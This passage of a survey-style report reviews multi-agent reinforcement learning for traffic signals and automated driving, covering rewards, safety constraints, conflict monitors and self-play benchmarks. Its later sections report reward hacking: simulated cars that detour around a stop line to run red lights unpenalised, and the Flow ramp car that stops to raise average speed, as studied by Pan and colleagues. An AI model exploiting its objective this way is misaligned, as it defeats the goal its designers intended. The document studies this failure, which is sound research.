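No algorithm beat a fixed-time plan on the Cologne corridor, where signals are close together and coordination should matter most. Ault and Sharon used default settings, and they think tuning might have made QMIX and COMA perform well. The test therefore shows that these methods are hard to use on traffic signals, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

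Newer designs do better on the standard CityFlow networks. Zhang and colleagues compared CoordLight with conventional controllers and with earlier learned ones, including SocialLight, whose agents each estimate how much they contribute to their neighbourhood. The table gives average travel times in seconds for some of the controllers. The Jinan and Hangzhou columns show each city's busiest traffic, and the two Manhattan columns show lighter and heavier traffic.

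| Controller | Jinan, 12 junctions | Hangzhou, 16 junctions | Manhattan, 196 junctions | Manhattan, heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 346 | 359 | 1,507 | 1,660 |
| MaxPressure | 274 | 349 | 1,180 | 1,536 |
| CoLight | 276 | 297 | 1,222 | 1,476 |
| MPLight | 301 | 282 | 1,168 | 1,597 |
| SocialLight | 218 | 289 | 772 | 1,107 |
| CoordLight | 199 | 251 | 748 | 1,039 |

CoordLight cut travel times by 30 to 50 per cent compared with fixed-time control. CoLight and MPLight did only slightly better than MaxPressure, or worse, in Jinan and Manhattan. A version of MaxPressure that also counts moving cars beat both, with travel times of 254 seconds in Jinan and 1,060 seconds in the lighter Manhattan traffic.

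Better coordination explains only part of CoordLight's lead, because IPPO and SocialLight improved in Manhattan too when Zhang and colleagues gave them CoordLight's six lane measurements. Each simulation stops after an hour and counts any car still on the road as having arrived at that moment, which probably makes the slowest controllers look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each network and traffic pattern and tested it on the same pattern, so the results don't measure how well it would perform on a different pattern.

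### Shared or separate rewards

CoordLight and IDQN both succeed without a team reward for the whole network. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, tested directly whether a team reward helps. Using the 196 Manhattan signals in SUMO, they kept the learning method the same and varied only which agents' rewards are used to estimate whether an agent's action went better or worse than expected.

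| Rewards that count for each agent | Average queue | Average wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 6.77 | 298 |
| Its own and its neighbours' | 6.68 | 276 |
| All within two junctions | 6.50 | 259 |
| All 196 junctions | 15.62 | 969 |

The agents with a team reward hardly learned. Their total score was 36 per cent lower than that of the agents with neighbourhood rewards, even though the team reward measured exactly that total. This is the credit assignment problem again, because the changing scores of 195 other junctions obscure the effect of each signal's own choices.

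The first three rows are too close to rank because average waits varied by around 50 seconds between the three training runs. Zhao and Li conclude that at these junctions, an agent's own queue already reflects most of the effect of its actions. They also built a small artificial game where this isn't true. Each of 20 agents in a ring can take an action that benefits itself but harms the next two. Agents that counted only their own rewards all took the harmful action, while agents that also counted their neighbours' rewards learned to avoid it. Signals are in a similar position when one junction's green fills the next street until it blocks, so neighbourhood rewards should help most in dense, congested areas.

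Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, give every signal the same network-wide reward, based on how many cars are moving and how many are waiting. Their algorithm beat IPPO, in which signals learn independently, by 10.3 per cent, and MAPPO, which adds a central critic to IPPO, by 12.6 per cent. By these margins, the central critic gave no advantage.

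Li and colleagues argue that the multi-agent approach is unnecessary because a city's control centre can see every road and set every signal. They say that splitting the job among agents with partial views creates a problem that didn't exist. To keep the number of joint actions manageable, their single agent picks one junction at a time and either shifts its green by 2 seconds or leaves it unchanged, so 16 signals would need only 48 actions. In SUMO, the average travel time was 63 per cent of that under a fixed plan.

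The drawback is slow control. The agent acts once every 100 seconds, so it takes about 17 minutes to move one junction from its starting split of 50 seconds to the limit of 70, and no other signal changes during that time. Li and colleagues compared their controller only with the fixed plan, so the experiment doesn't show that one agent does better than several.

These results favour training the signals with local or neighbourhood rewards and evaluating the whole network against the shared goal. A team reward correctly represents the city's goal, but in a large network it gives each signal very little information about what to do.

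### Collisions under learned control

None of these rewards includes crashes. In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured how collisions change when a controller learns only to reduce waiting. They simulated two isolated junctions in SUMO, one invented and one copied from Cologne. To produce collisions, they raised the probability that a driver ignores cars already in the junction.

Du and colleagues focus on left turns, which in right-hand traffic cross the path of oncoming cars. In a protected left turn, turning cars have a green light while oncoming traffic has a red. In a permitted left turn, both have green and the turning driver has to find a gap. Permitted turns reduce delay but cause more crashes. Du and colleagues turned official guidelines into a rule for when a permitted turn is unsafe. For example, it is unsafe if more than 15 per cent of oncoming cars go faster than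 45 mph (72 km/h).

A designer can insert such a rule at several points:

- **The action.** The rule checks the agent's choice, and if the choice includes an unsafe permitted turn, the left-turn signal goes red. This is a hard constraint.
- **The loss function**, the error that training tries to reduce. An extra term grows with the difference between the agent's preferences and the safe choice.
- **The reward.** The agent pays a penalty based on the same difference.
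- **The observation.** The agent receives the rule's verdict as an extra input. This has to go with a change to the loss or the reward, because otherwise the agent has no reason to use it.

Du and colleagues tested these versions with two learning methods. The table shows averages over ten runs of the second method, IPPO, at the invented junction. The last two rows show results for earlier ways to trade safety against speed, one using a combined reward and the other using combined value estimates.

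| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety rule | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Fixed-time | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Rule in the action | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Rule in the loss | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| Rule in the reward | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Combined reward | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Combined values | 25.5 | 7.3 |

The learned controller without a safety rule had the shortest delay but 3.5 times as many collisions as the fixed-time plan. It also had the most collisions in the tests with the first learning method. Du and colleagues found that collisions generally increased when the agent could show the phases in any order, and they give this as one reason most real signals keep a fixed cycle.

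In the main experiments at the invented junction, putting the rule in the reward cut collisions by 99.3 per cent, and putting it in the action cut them by 93.9 per cent. At the Cologne junction, putting the rule in the action cut collisions by 86 per cent. Overall, Du and colleagues report over 99 per cent fewer collisions than with the unrestricted learner, and an average wait about 30 per cent shorter than under fixed-time control. The two safest versions had about 55 per cent more delay than the unrestricted learner, but much less than the fixed-time plan. Adding the verdict to the observation made no clear difference.

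The version that blocks unsafe actions should in theory prevent every collision, but some remained, all during yellow. In one case, a car turned left on green while an oncoming car drove in on yellow. In another, a car entered on yellow and was still in the junction when its light turned red and the cross traffic started. The rule covered only left turns, so it didn't affect the timing of the yellow. The version with the rule in the reward avoided some of these collisions, but a penalty can't guarantee that they will always be avoided.

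The experiment tested each junction in isolation, so it does not show how the rule affects a coordinated group of junctions. It also assumed that the detectors make no errors. As with other simulated conflicts, comparing counts between controllers is more informative than any single count.

### Timing limits and measured conflicts

Later work has tried other ways to bring safety or fairness into signal control. Satheesh and Powell limit how long a light can stay green and how many times in a row a phase or an individual light can miss its turn. Training penalizes agents for breaking these limits and gives the penalty more weight if violations exceed a set level. The penalty is an average over all lights and junctions, so a light that never turned green would add little to it. The limits mainly protect drivers from long waits. None sets a minimum green or yellow time, and the experiments didn't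 measure collisions.

*Sim2Signal* (2026) includes near misses in its score for controllers. A car is in conflict when its time-to-collision with the car ahead falls below 1.5 seconds, and each car counts at most once per run. Actual collisions do not affect the score, because SUMO's drivers normally brake in time. The measure covers only rear-end conflicts, on the grounds that these are the ones signals cause. It would therefore miss the left-turn crashes in SafeLight, where the choice between permitted and protected turns clearly made a difference.

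Rear-end conflicts are relevant to the fastest learned controllers, which can change phase very often. In the CoordLight experiments, the controller makes a decision every 5 seconds and each phase change starts with 2 seconds of yellow, so a green can last just 3 seconds. FHWA's formula gives a yellow of 3.2 seconds for a car approaching at 30 mph. With only 2 seconds, drivers between about 27 and 43 metres from the stop line when the yellow begins can neither brake comfortably nor reach the junction before red. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method also works with other sets of actions, but a city that imposed normal minimum times would probably lose part of the measured gain.

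Nuthakki (2025), in *Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment*, trained signals with a reward that puts safety ahead of speed. Serious collisions and collisions between vehicles fell to less than a third of the baseline, but so did the total distance travelled. Driving a third as far would lead to about a third as many collisions even if the roads were no safer, so collisions per kilometre would have been a better measure.

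On motorways, agents can control speed limits and ramp signals, which release cars onto the main road a few at a time. In *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated an 18-kilometre expressway in Changchun, China, on stretches where some cars merge while others leave. Because time-to-collision can't be collected for every car on such a road in real time, they used traffic data to fit formulas that predict the risk of merging and exiting collisions from quantities that ordinary detectors can measure. They included the predicted risk in the reward. A conventional optimiser sets the speed limits and ramp flows within fixed bounds, and the learned agents only make small corrections. The reward depends on the accuracy of the risk formulas, which may no longer hold if an agent changes the traffic a lot.

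### Pedestrians

In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) included pedestrians in the goal. They simulated a 750-metre road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina, with one junction and seven mid-block pedestrian crossings. One agent controlled all eight signals. They estimated pedestrian numbers from campus Wi-Fi logs and car traffic from 21 minutes of video.

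The reward includes a penalty that grows exponentially with the product of the number of pedestrians waiting and the longest wait, and a similar penalty for cars. If five people are waiting at one of the crossings between junctions and nobody is at the others, the penalty is about 7 when the longest wait is 4 seconds and about 55 when it is 8. This gives the agent a stronger incentive to avoid leaving anyone waiting for a long time than a plain sum of waiting times would.

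At twice the measured traffic, the agent cut the average wait under fixed-time signals from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds for pedestrians and from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for cars. Poudel and colleagues also simulated the road with unsignalised crossings, which is close to how it works today. Pedestrians waited about as long as they did with the agent, but in heavy traffic there were on average up to 28 conflicts in which a driver and a pedestrian had to work out who would go first.

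*DeCoR* (2026), which optimises the layout and signals of a street's crossings together, cut the average pedestrian wait by 79 per cent compared with fixed-time signals, from 5.95 to 1.26 seconds. It had no conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles at any level of traffic. If a signal never gives cars and pedestrians green at the same crossing, conflicts can arise only when somebody disobeys it, so the lack of conflicts is not very surprising. The result shows that waits can be shortened without conflicting greens, but not what happens when people cross on red.

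A roadside unit can also detect pedestrians hidden from approaching cars. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the unit does this by combining a laser scanner at the junction with data from connected cars. It then steers and brakes all connected cars near the junction. It learns from one reward for their joint action, which covers safety and efficiency, and treats pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary cars as traffic it can detect but not control. In a small trial on a Tokyo campus, it took about 42 milliseconds to decide, and the cars stopped 8.5 metres short of pedestrians. Central control of cars is more realistic here than across a city, because the unit handles only the few cars nearby and hands control back once they have passed.

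### What phases and conflict monitors rule out

A learned controller normally chooses from a list of signal phases that engineers have checked beforehand, so even an untrained agent that picks at random can't give green to two crossing streams. Most of the experiments above work this way, and the phase list is their main hard constraint for safety.

The roadside signal cabinet contains a separate safeguard against faulty equipment. WSDOT, Washington State's transport department, supplies a conflict monitor with every controller cabinet and tests the monitors. The monitor checks the signals and doesn't depend on the program that chose them. *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor*, a patent, lists faults it can catch, including a malfunctioning controller, a failed switch, wrong wiring and a bad supply voltage. In Texas, the signals should flash red in every direction when the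 monitor detects a malfunction, according to TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*. Drivers then treat the junction as a four-way stop. The flashing continues until a technician repairs the fault, according to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* (2021). A bug in a learned controller could therefore cause long queues without producing conflicting greens.

Many dangers remain, because the signals can be correct while the drivers are still at risk:

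- A permitted left turn is a legitimate combination of greens, so neither the phase list nor the monitor prevents it. Most of the collisions that SafeLight removed came from such turns.
- Some drivers run red lights, and long waits may tempt more of them to do so.
- A yellow that is too short, or a missing red clearance interval, leaves cars in the junction when the cross traffic starts.
- Frequent phase changes make more drivers brake suddenly, which can lead to rear-end crashes.
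- Cars turning right may cross the path of pedestrians. CoordLight's phases and those of Satheesh and Powell let right-turning cars go at any time, and the CityFlow streets on which Zhang and colleagues tested CoordLight have no pedestrians for them to hit.

Jefferson County also notes that a storm or crash sometimes twists a signal head, so that drivers on one road see the green meant for another. No controller can detect this danger from its own outputs.

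## Simulation experiments on driving in teams and in self-play

Researchers train groups of simulated cars in two main ways. In a driving team, the cars share a reward, or each car's reward depends partly on what happens to the others. In self-play, each car earns a reward only for its own trip.

### Rewards that count other drivers

Like the neighbourhood rewards for signals, a car's reward can include other people's results, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose a car on a motorway can lose 3 seconds by slowing down to let another car merge from a slip road, which saves the merging car 10 seconds. If the merging driver's time has a weight of w, the car makes room when 10w > 3, so when w is above 0.3. If two cars behind also lose 3 seconds each and count with the same weight, w has to be above 0.75. With four cars behind, the others lose more in total than the merging driver gains, and no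 weight makes slowing down worthwhile. Whether the car makes room therefore depends on whose time the reward counts as well as on the weight.

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the importance a person gives to the welfare of others. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, built this idea into the rewards of simulated cars and called the method SymCoDrive. Each self-driving car's reward is

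λ_E × (own driving) + λ_C × (results of other self-driving cars) + λ_S × (results of human drivers)

The own-driving part of the reward covers things like distance, speed and smoothness. The last part adds 1 when a human driver who is trying to merge succeeds. It also includes the speed of each nearby human driver, weighted less the further away that driver is. If the weight is inversely proportional to distance, a driver 10 metres away counts ten times as much as one 100 metres away, so a driver held up far behind has little effect on the reward.

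Toghi and colleagues designed a merge that requires more than one considerate car. One self-driving car has to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it while the cars ahead speed up to open a gap. During training, one car learned for a number of episodes while the others kept an older policy fixed, and then all of them received the new policy.

When a human driver tried to merge, most attempts failed whether each self-driving car's reward counted only that car or the self-driving cars as a group. Most succeeded once the reward also included human drivers. When the merging car was self-driving, counting the self-driving cars as a group was enough for almost every merge to succeed, while more than half of the attempts failed when each car's reward counted only itself.

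Traffic as a whole did best when the cars were moderately altruistic. Strongly altruistic cars blocked the traffic behind them until the merging car was safely on the motorway, while weakly altruistic cars braked at first, then sped up and passed it. The merge succeeded in both cases.

The choice of neural network also greatly affected the crash rate. With one older network, cars crashed in 6 per cent of episodes when the starting positions resembled those in training, and in 79 per cent when they varied most. With the network that Toghi and colleagues designed, the figures were 3 and 5 per cent. The "human" drivers in all these tests followed fixed rules, so the experiment can't show whether real drivers would take advantage of cars that always make room.

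### Finding the car that caused the danger

Under a team reward, all the cars are penalised equally for a crash. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) tries to identify which car created the risk. Its cars also merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers. The goal is to maximise the sum of all the cars' rewards, but each car has its own limit on a safety cost that counts collisions and short times-to-collision.

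CARGO first estimates which cars influence which. This is difficult because two cars may brake together either because one reacts to the other or because both react to the same jam. A network predicts a car's next action from what its neighbour has just done. CARGO then compares this prediction with the average prediction over all the actions the neighbour could have taken, and a large difference suggests influence. The network also receives a summary of recent traffic, which should account for shared causes such as a jam.

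The second step estimates risk. A car can accelerate, brake, keep its speed or change lane to either side. For each of the five actions, a generative model produces eight possible versions of the next few moments, and the action's risk is the average cost of the worst two. CARGO then builds a more careful version of the car's policy by shifting probability towards low-risk actions. The car's responsibility is the amount by which the risk of its actual action exceeds the average risk under the careful version, or zero if it doesn't.

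Suppose a car accelerates 60 per cent of the time and brakes 40 per cent, and the estimated risks are 3 and 1. With CARGO's settings, the careful version accelerates only about 17 per cent of the time, so its average risk is 1.34. A car that accelerates therefore has a responsibility of 3 − 1.34 = 1.66, and a car that brakes has none. If both actions had a risk of 3, the car would have no responsibility whichever it chose, because it couldn't have avoided the danger. Comparing against the careful version also avoids having to choose a single default action.

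Training then requires larger risk reductions from the more responsible cars, up to half of what one update can achieve. If an update would take any car over its cost limit, the program corrects the update, or keeps the old policy if no correction works. After training, the cars drive using only their policies.

The table gives the percentage of test runs in which every car on the slip road merged without a collision, and the percentage that had a collision. Light traffic means four to six vehicles and heavy traffic eight to ten. MPC is a conventional planner, and Safe-MAA2C is an earlier learned method for merging.

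| Controller | Merged, light | Crashed, light | Merged, medium | Crashed, medium | Merged, heavy | Crashed, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 73.7 | 16.7 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 18.7 | 45.0 |
| MAPPO | 78.7 | 10.7 | 48.3 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Safe-MAA2C | 83.3 | 2.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 10.7 |
| CARGO | 88.0 | 2.0 | 50.7 | 2.7 | 31.0 | 4.7 |

Each figure comes from 300 test runs. In light traffic, CARGO had crashes in 6 runs and Safe-MAA2C in 7, a difference too small to be meaningful. In heavy traffic, the counts were 14 and 32, which is much more convincing evidence of an advantage for CARGO. However, 64 per cent of CARGO's runs in heavy traffic ended without a crash but with at least one car still not merged. Its crash rate in heavy traffic, about one run in 21, is also far too high for a real slip road.

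Changing CARGO to spread blame evenly over all the cars lowered their average speed in heavy traffic from 22.0 to 13.9 m/s and the success rate from 31 to 13 per cent. Crashes rose only from 14 to 20 in 300 runs. The main effect was to slow all the cars, including those that had done nothing dangerous.

Teng and colleagues also replaced CARGO's safety mechanism with an adjustable penalty weight, the common way to enforce a cost limit. In light traffic, this raised the crash rate from 2.0 to 22.7 per cent, which suggests that how a program enforces a limit can matter as much as the limit itself.

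CARGO can misidentify which cars influence each other when the influence is weak. In one test where the true links were known, car B sometimes copied car A, car C sometimes copied B, and a hidden preference affected all three. When B and C each copied 20 per cent of the time, CARGO found both true links and almost no false ones. At 10 per cent, it still found the true links in more than 90 per cent of cases, but in 68 per cent of cases it also wrongly reported that A influenced C directly.

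CoTV, which Guo, Cheng and Wang described in 2022, trains traffic lights and connected self-driving cars as a team in SUMO. Each signal cooperates only with the nearest such car on each incoming road, which keeps the number of agents manageable. The system aims to cut travel time, fuel use and emissions together. A car that knows when the light will change can slow down early and arrive on green without stopping.

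### How a car learns by self-play

In self-play, no car has a reason to help another except to avoid a crash or a delay of its own. Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, modelled much of their training on an earlier system called Gigaflow. It works like this:

1. The simulator picks a random area of 200 by 200 metres on the map and places 32 vehicles in it, about a tenth of them parked. It adds up to 48 stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who walk along fixed paths.
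2. Each car gets up to eight waypoints, on average five seconds apart, and its own random weights for the penalties.
3. Ten times a second, every car receives the positions and speeds of the road users near it, the shape of the road, the traffic lights, its next two waypoints and its own weights. The shared network returns a steering angle and an acceleration.
4. The simulator moves all the cars at once and gives each its own reward.
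5. The learning algorithm updates the shared network from the experience of all the cars, which then drive with the new version.

In self-play, the simulated traffic improves along with the policy being trained. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) call this an automatic curriculum in *TerraZero*, since nobody has to design increasingly difficult training scenarios. The disadvantage is that all the other drivers behave like the policy being trained.

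The Tartu reward follows Gigaflow's, and the table gives its main terms. "Up to" marks the terms whose weight differs from car to car. A step is a tenth of a second.

| What the car does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hits another vehicle at 10 m/s | up to −2 |
| Hits the edge of the road at 10 m/s | up to −2 |
| Crosses a stop line while the light is red | up to −1 |
| Brakes, accelerates or corners harder than 3 m/s² | up to −0.01 per step |
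| Faces against the direction of the lane | up to −0.025 per step |
| Drives along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | +0.00025 per step |

There is also a small reward for staying near the middle of the lane. No item in the list covers speed limits, stop signs or rights of way.

Low penalty weights make some cars drive carelessly. A car with a red-light weight of 0.1 gets a smaller penalty for running a red light than the 0.25 reward it gets for reaching the next waypoint. In the last part of training, 49 per cent of collisions between cars involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of all pairs contain such a car. The other car's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes both drivers, so a careful driver has limited ability to prevent one alone.

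### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained Gigaflow's cars on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without any human examples. One machine with eight graphics processors simulates 42 years of driving per hour. After training, the cars drove more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or leaving the road), or 17.5 years of continuous driving by the paper's count. That implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. At that speed, the training distance equals about 9,000 years of driving, which one such machine could simulate in about nine days.

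Three million km is nearly four times the 800,000 km that American drivers cover per police-reported crash. But the cars in this test drove among copies of themselves, and the simulator gave each one the exact positions of the others. The figure is good evidence that the policy works with copies of itself, but much weaker evidence of how it would do among people.

Gigaflow also did well in tests with other traffic. On three sets of CARLA routes it scored between 92 and 99 out of 100. On recorded scenes in Waymax, where simple rules controlled the other cars, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.61 per cent when the simulator replayed the original human driving.

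Wu and colleagues point out that Gigaflow trained only on stretched or otherwise transformed versions of one synthetic road network, in scenes without construction zones, groups of crashed cars or jaywalkers. They add that every kind of road user moved like a bicycle or car of a different size, and that a script controlled the pedestrians in some tests.

### Rebuilding Gigaflow in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. They compared two small networks, Deep Sets and a Transformer, each with about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. Deep Sets summarises nearby objects by taking the largest value of each feature across them. The Transformer uses attention instead and runs more slowly, so it got 57 years of driving experience in the same training time, against 630 for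 Deep Sets.

On CARLA, a car's score for a route is the share it completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infringement. The table gives the averages.

| Test | Gigaflow | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0, driving score | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Leaderboard 1.0, route completed (%) | 97 | 56 | 84 |
| Leaderboard 1.0, infringement factor | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
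| LAV routes, driving score | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| Longest6 routes, driving score | 92 | 18 | 23 |

The two Tartu networks got nearly the same score on the first benchmark for different reasons. Deep Sets often failed to finish, while the Transformer drove much further but broke more rules. Gigaflow also had an advantage because it trained on CARLA's maps and the Tartu networks did not.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, no other relevant vehicle was at the junction and the car drove on. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14 per cent, about 16 cases, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The reward design explains most of this behaviour. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and because yield signs are far more common there, the designers decided not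 to penalise crossing these lines.

They also examined 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. About 84 per cent occurred because the Tartu simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. In the Tartu simulator, a car breaks the rule if it touches the stop line while the light is red. In CARLA, a car that has already crossed the line also breaks the rule if it hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red. A car that had learned the Tartu rule perfectly would still get these penalties in CARLA.

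The other 16 per cent came from a loophole in the reward. The stop line covers only the lanes that lead into the junction, so the cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and crossed on red without the penalty of 1 for crossing the line. The penalty for facing the wrong way is at most 0.25 per second, so a short detour loses less reward. Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through the junction itself on red. They can't explain why Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights, since as far as they know its lights and reward worked in much the same way.

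Other failures came from the policy relying on other drivers to give way. The car would pull out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The two approaching cars braked in time but then stayed where they were, because CARLA's scripted driver did nothing to clear the road. In self-play, the policy could rely on the other car to help. Cars got stuck in 17 per cent of the CARLA scenarios, either in this way or by stopping in the middle of a tight turn.

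Collisions were fairly rare. Across the three sets of routes, the Transformer was in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, who had appeared on the road just in front of it. Of the 15, two happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop, three happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane, and five were sideswipes. In four others a scripted car ran into it, and one route started with its car already in a collision. Its collision record was broadly similar to Gigaflow's, so its low scores reflect problems with rules and navigation more than crashes. It did worse in Waymax, where it collided in 2.2 per cent of scenes, about five times Gigaflow's rate.

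### Pedestrians and cyclists who learn too

The pedestrians in Tartu's simulator never react to cars. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together from scratch, each kind with its own way of moving and its own reward. Pedestrians get no reward for following lanes, and their penalties for walking in the road or at unusual speeds are mild enough to let them jaywalk occasionally. Cyclists prefer the edge of the lane. A car receives twice the usual penalty if it hits a pedestrian. All three kinds share the part of the network that interprets the scene, but each has its own part for memory and decisions.

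The group has no team reward, so Chang and colleagues describe the setting as mixed-motive.

On InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult scenes with jaywalkers, overtaking, construction zones and accident sites, the cars scored 67.5 out of 100 across the official 80 scenes. Cars that had trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a wider set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.1 and 66.7. The smaller difference would make sense if practice with people who react to the car helps mostly in scenes with many such people. However, the second group trained without cyclists as well as without pedestrians that learn, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

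SHRED also scored slightly higher than Gigaflow (0.631 against 0.619) on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. When Chang and colleagues gave all three kinds of road user the same movements and rewards, the score fell to 0.604. The test does not measure safety, and a policy could lose points by driving more carefully than the people in the recordings.

Some group behaviour appeared without a reward for it. As the number of pedestrians in a scene rose from 64 to 1,024, more of them walked in clusters and in the same direction as their neighbours. Chang and colleagues ruled out crowding alone as the cause by comparing them with pedestrians who stood still, but people who share pavements and crossings would probably line up to some extent without reacting to each other.

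### Does self-play beat ordinary traffic?

SHRED compares two versions of self-play, so it doesn't show whether self-play is better than training among simple scripted cars. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, tests this. Training starts from recorded scenes in nuPlan, a public driving dataset. In the standard version, only one car in each scene learns, and the others replay their recorded movements or follow the car ahead by a fixed rule. In the self-play version, the learning policy also controls up to ten other vehicles.

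The engineers then ran both policies on six sets of nuPlan scenes and scored them out of 100 for progress, safety, compliance and comfort. The single learner averaged 93.01. Basic self-play averaged 93.11 and beat it on three of the six sets, but three variants with extra disturbances in training averaged 92.2 to 92.4, so there was no consistent gain over the single learner.

Xiaomi's engineers blame the benchmark, where the other cars replay recordings or follow simple rules, so a policy gains nothing from having learned to negotiate with drivers who respond. This explanation is plausible and fits SHRED's larger gains in scenes with more interaction. They use self-play for the cars they run on real roads, but their report doesn't compare those cars on the road with a policy trained without it.

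### Traffic rules that appeared without a reward

Sisask and colleagues built test scenes on the Tartu map to find out which rules the Transformer had learned. The table includes only behaviour that the reward did not directly specify.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Car starts in the wrong lane for its turn (128 scenes) | Changed lane before turning in all but one |
| Two cars on a collision course, one behind a yield line (63 scenes) | No collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent |
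| Person waiting at a crosswalk (64 scenes) | Car stopped in 39 per cent |
| Person walking over the crosswalk (64 scenes) | Car stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the person in 71 and in front in 15 |

The cars learned to turn from the correct lane, although for left turns they often moved into it only one to three seconds beforehand. They also learned to avoid each other at junctions. Both behaviors help a car reach its waypoints without hitting anything.

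When Sisask and colleagues hid the yield lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenes. The cars had not learned that the main road has priority and were evidently settling who went first in some other way. That works when both cars run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait. Cornelisse and colleagues add a small amount of human driving data to training because of mismatched conventions like this.

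The reward has a similar gap at crosswalks. The car isn't penalized for passing close behind someone who is walking away, as long as it doesn't hit them. Stopping for someone waiting at the kerb only loses time, because they aren't in the way. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past people who are waiting to cross. They have not found a general way to compute whether a car has properly given way at a yield line, so that rule is much harder to reward. Chang and colleagues likewise expect that conventions missing from their simulator and rewards may not emerge.

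Driving on the correct side of the road is a less clear example of a learned convention. Wu and colleagues report that their cars drove on the left in places with left-hand traffic, although nobody had explicitly taught them to. But the map gives the direction of every lane, and their simulator penalises driving against it, so the cars had to read the map correctly and did not have to discover the convention themselves.

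In a separate set of DriveZero experiments, cars that received the state of the traffic lights but no red-light penalty still ran a red in 3.88 per cent of scenes where the recorded human driver had obeyed it. Adding the penalty cut this to 2.03 per cent. It also lowered the cars' scores on all six sets of nuPlan scenes, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because the benchmark's score doesn't count red-light violations. The policy that averaged 93.01 was trained without a red-light penalty.

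## Simulation experiments in which the reward left something out

The Tartu cars that drove around the end of a stop line to cross on red exploited a gap in one rule. A whole group can also score well on its stated goal while defeating the intended one. Researchers call this reward hacking. The best-known traffic example comes from Flow, an extension of SUMO in which a learned policy controls some cars and a fixed model of human driving controls the rest.

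### The car that stopped on the ramp

In the Flow experiment, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes and use the average speed of all cars as a proxy reward. Faster traffic normally shortens commutes, so the two goals seem interchangeable.

Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges smoothly, the others slow down a little and all ten drive at 25 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the nine carry on at 30 m/s and the average is

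(9 × 30 + 0)/10 = 27 m/s

Blocking the ramp therefore gives the higher reward. Over 3 km, every car's commute takes 120 seconds if the car on the ramp merges. If it stops, the other nine commutes take 100 seconds, and the average commute exceeds 120 seconds once the tenth takes more than 300. The tenth car may never arrive, but the average speed is 27 m/s however long it has been stopped.

Blocking increases the reward only on a busy road. With n highway cars and one stopped car, the average speed is 30n/(n + 1), which exceeds 25 when n is above 5. If a second car is stuck behind the first, n has to be above 10.

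### What happened as the networks grew

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed proxy rewards, four of them for traffic, and then scored the policies on the intended goal. In traffic, that goal was short commutes with little acceleration. They repeated the training with increasingly large neural networks.

| Flaw in the traffic reward | Intended score fell with larger networks | Sudden change in behaviour |
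|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

When the reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge and slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, so it was hard to predict from tests of smaller networks. The intended score also fell when Pan and colleagues kept the network the same and let the cars choose their acceleration more finely, though the proxy score hardly changed.

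A flawed reward doesn't always do harm, as the first row shows, but it is hard to tell in advance which flaws matter. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues studied, reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and the intended reward were positively correlated across test runs. Only the merge with average speed showed a negative correlation.

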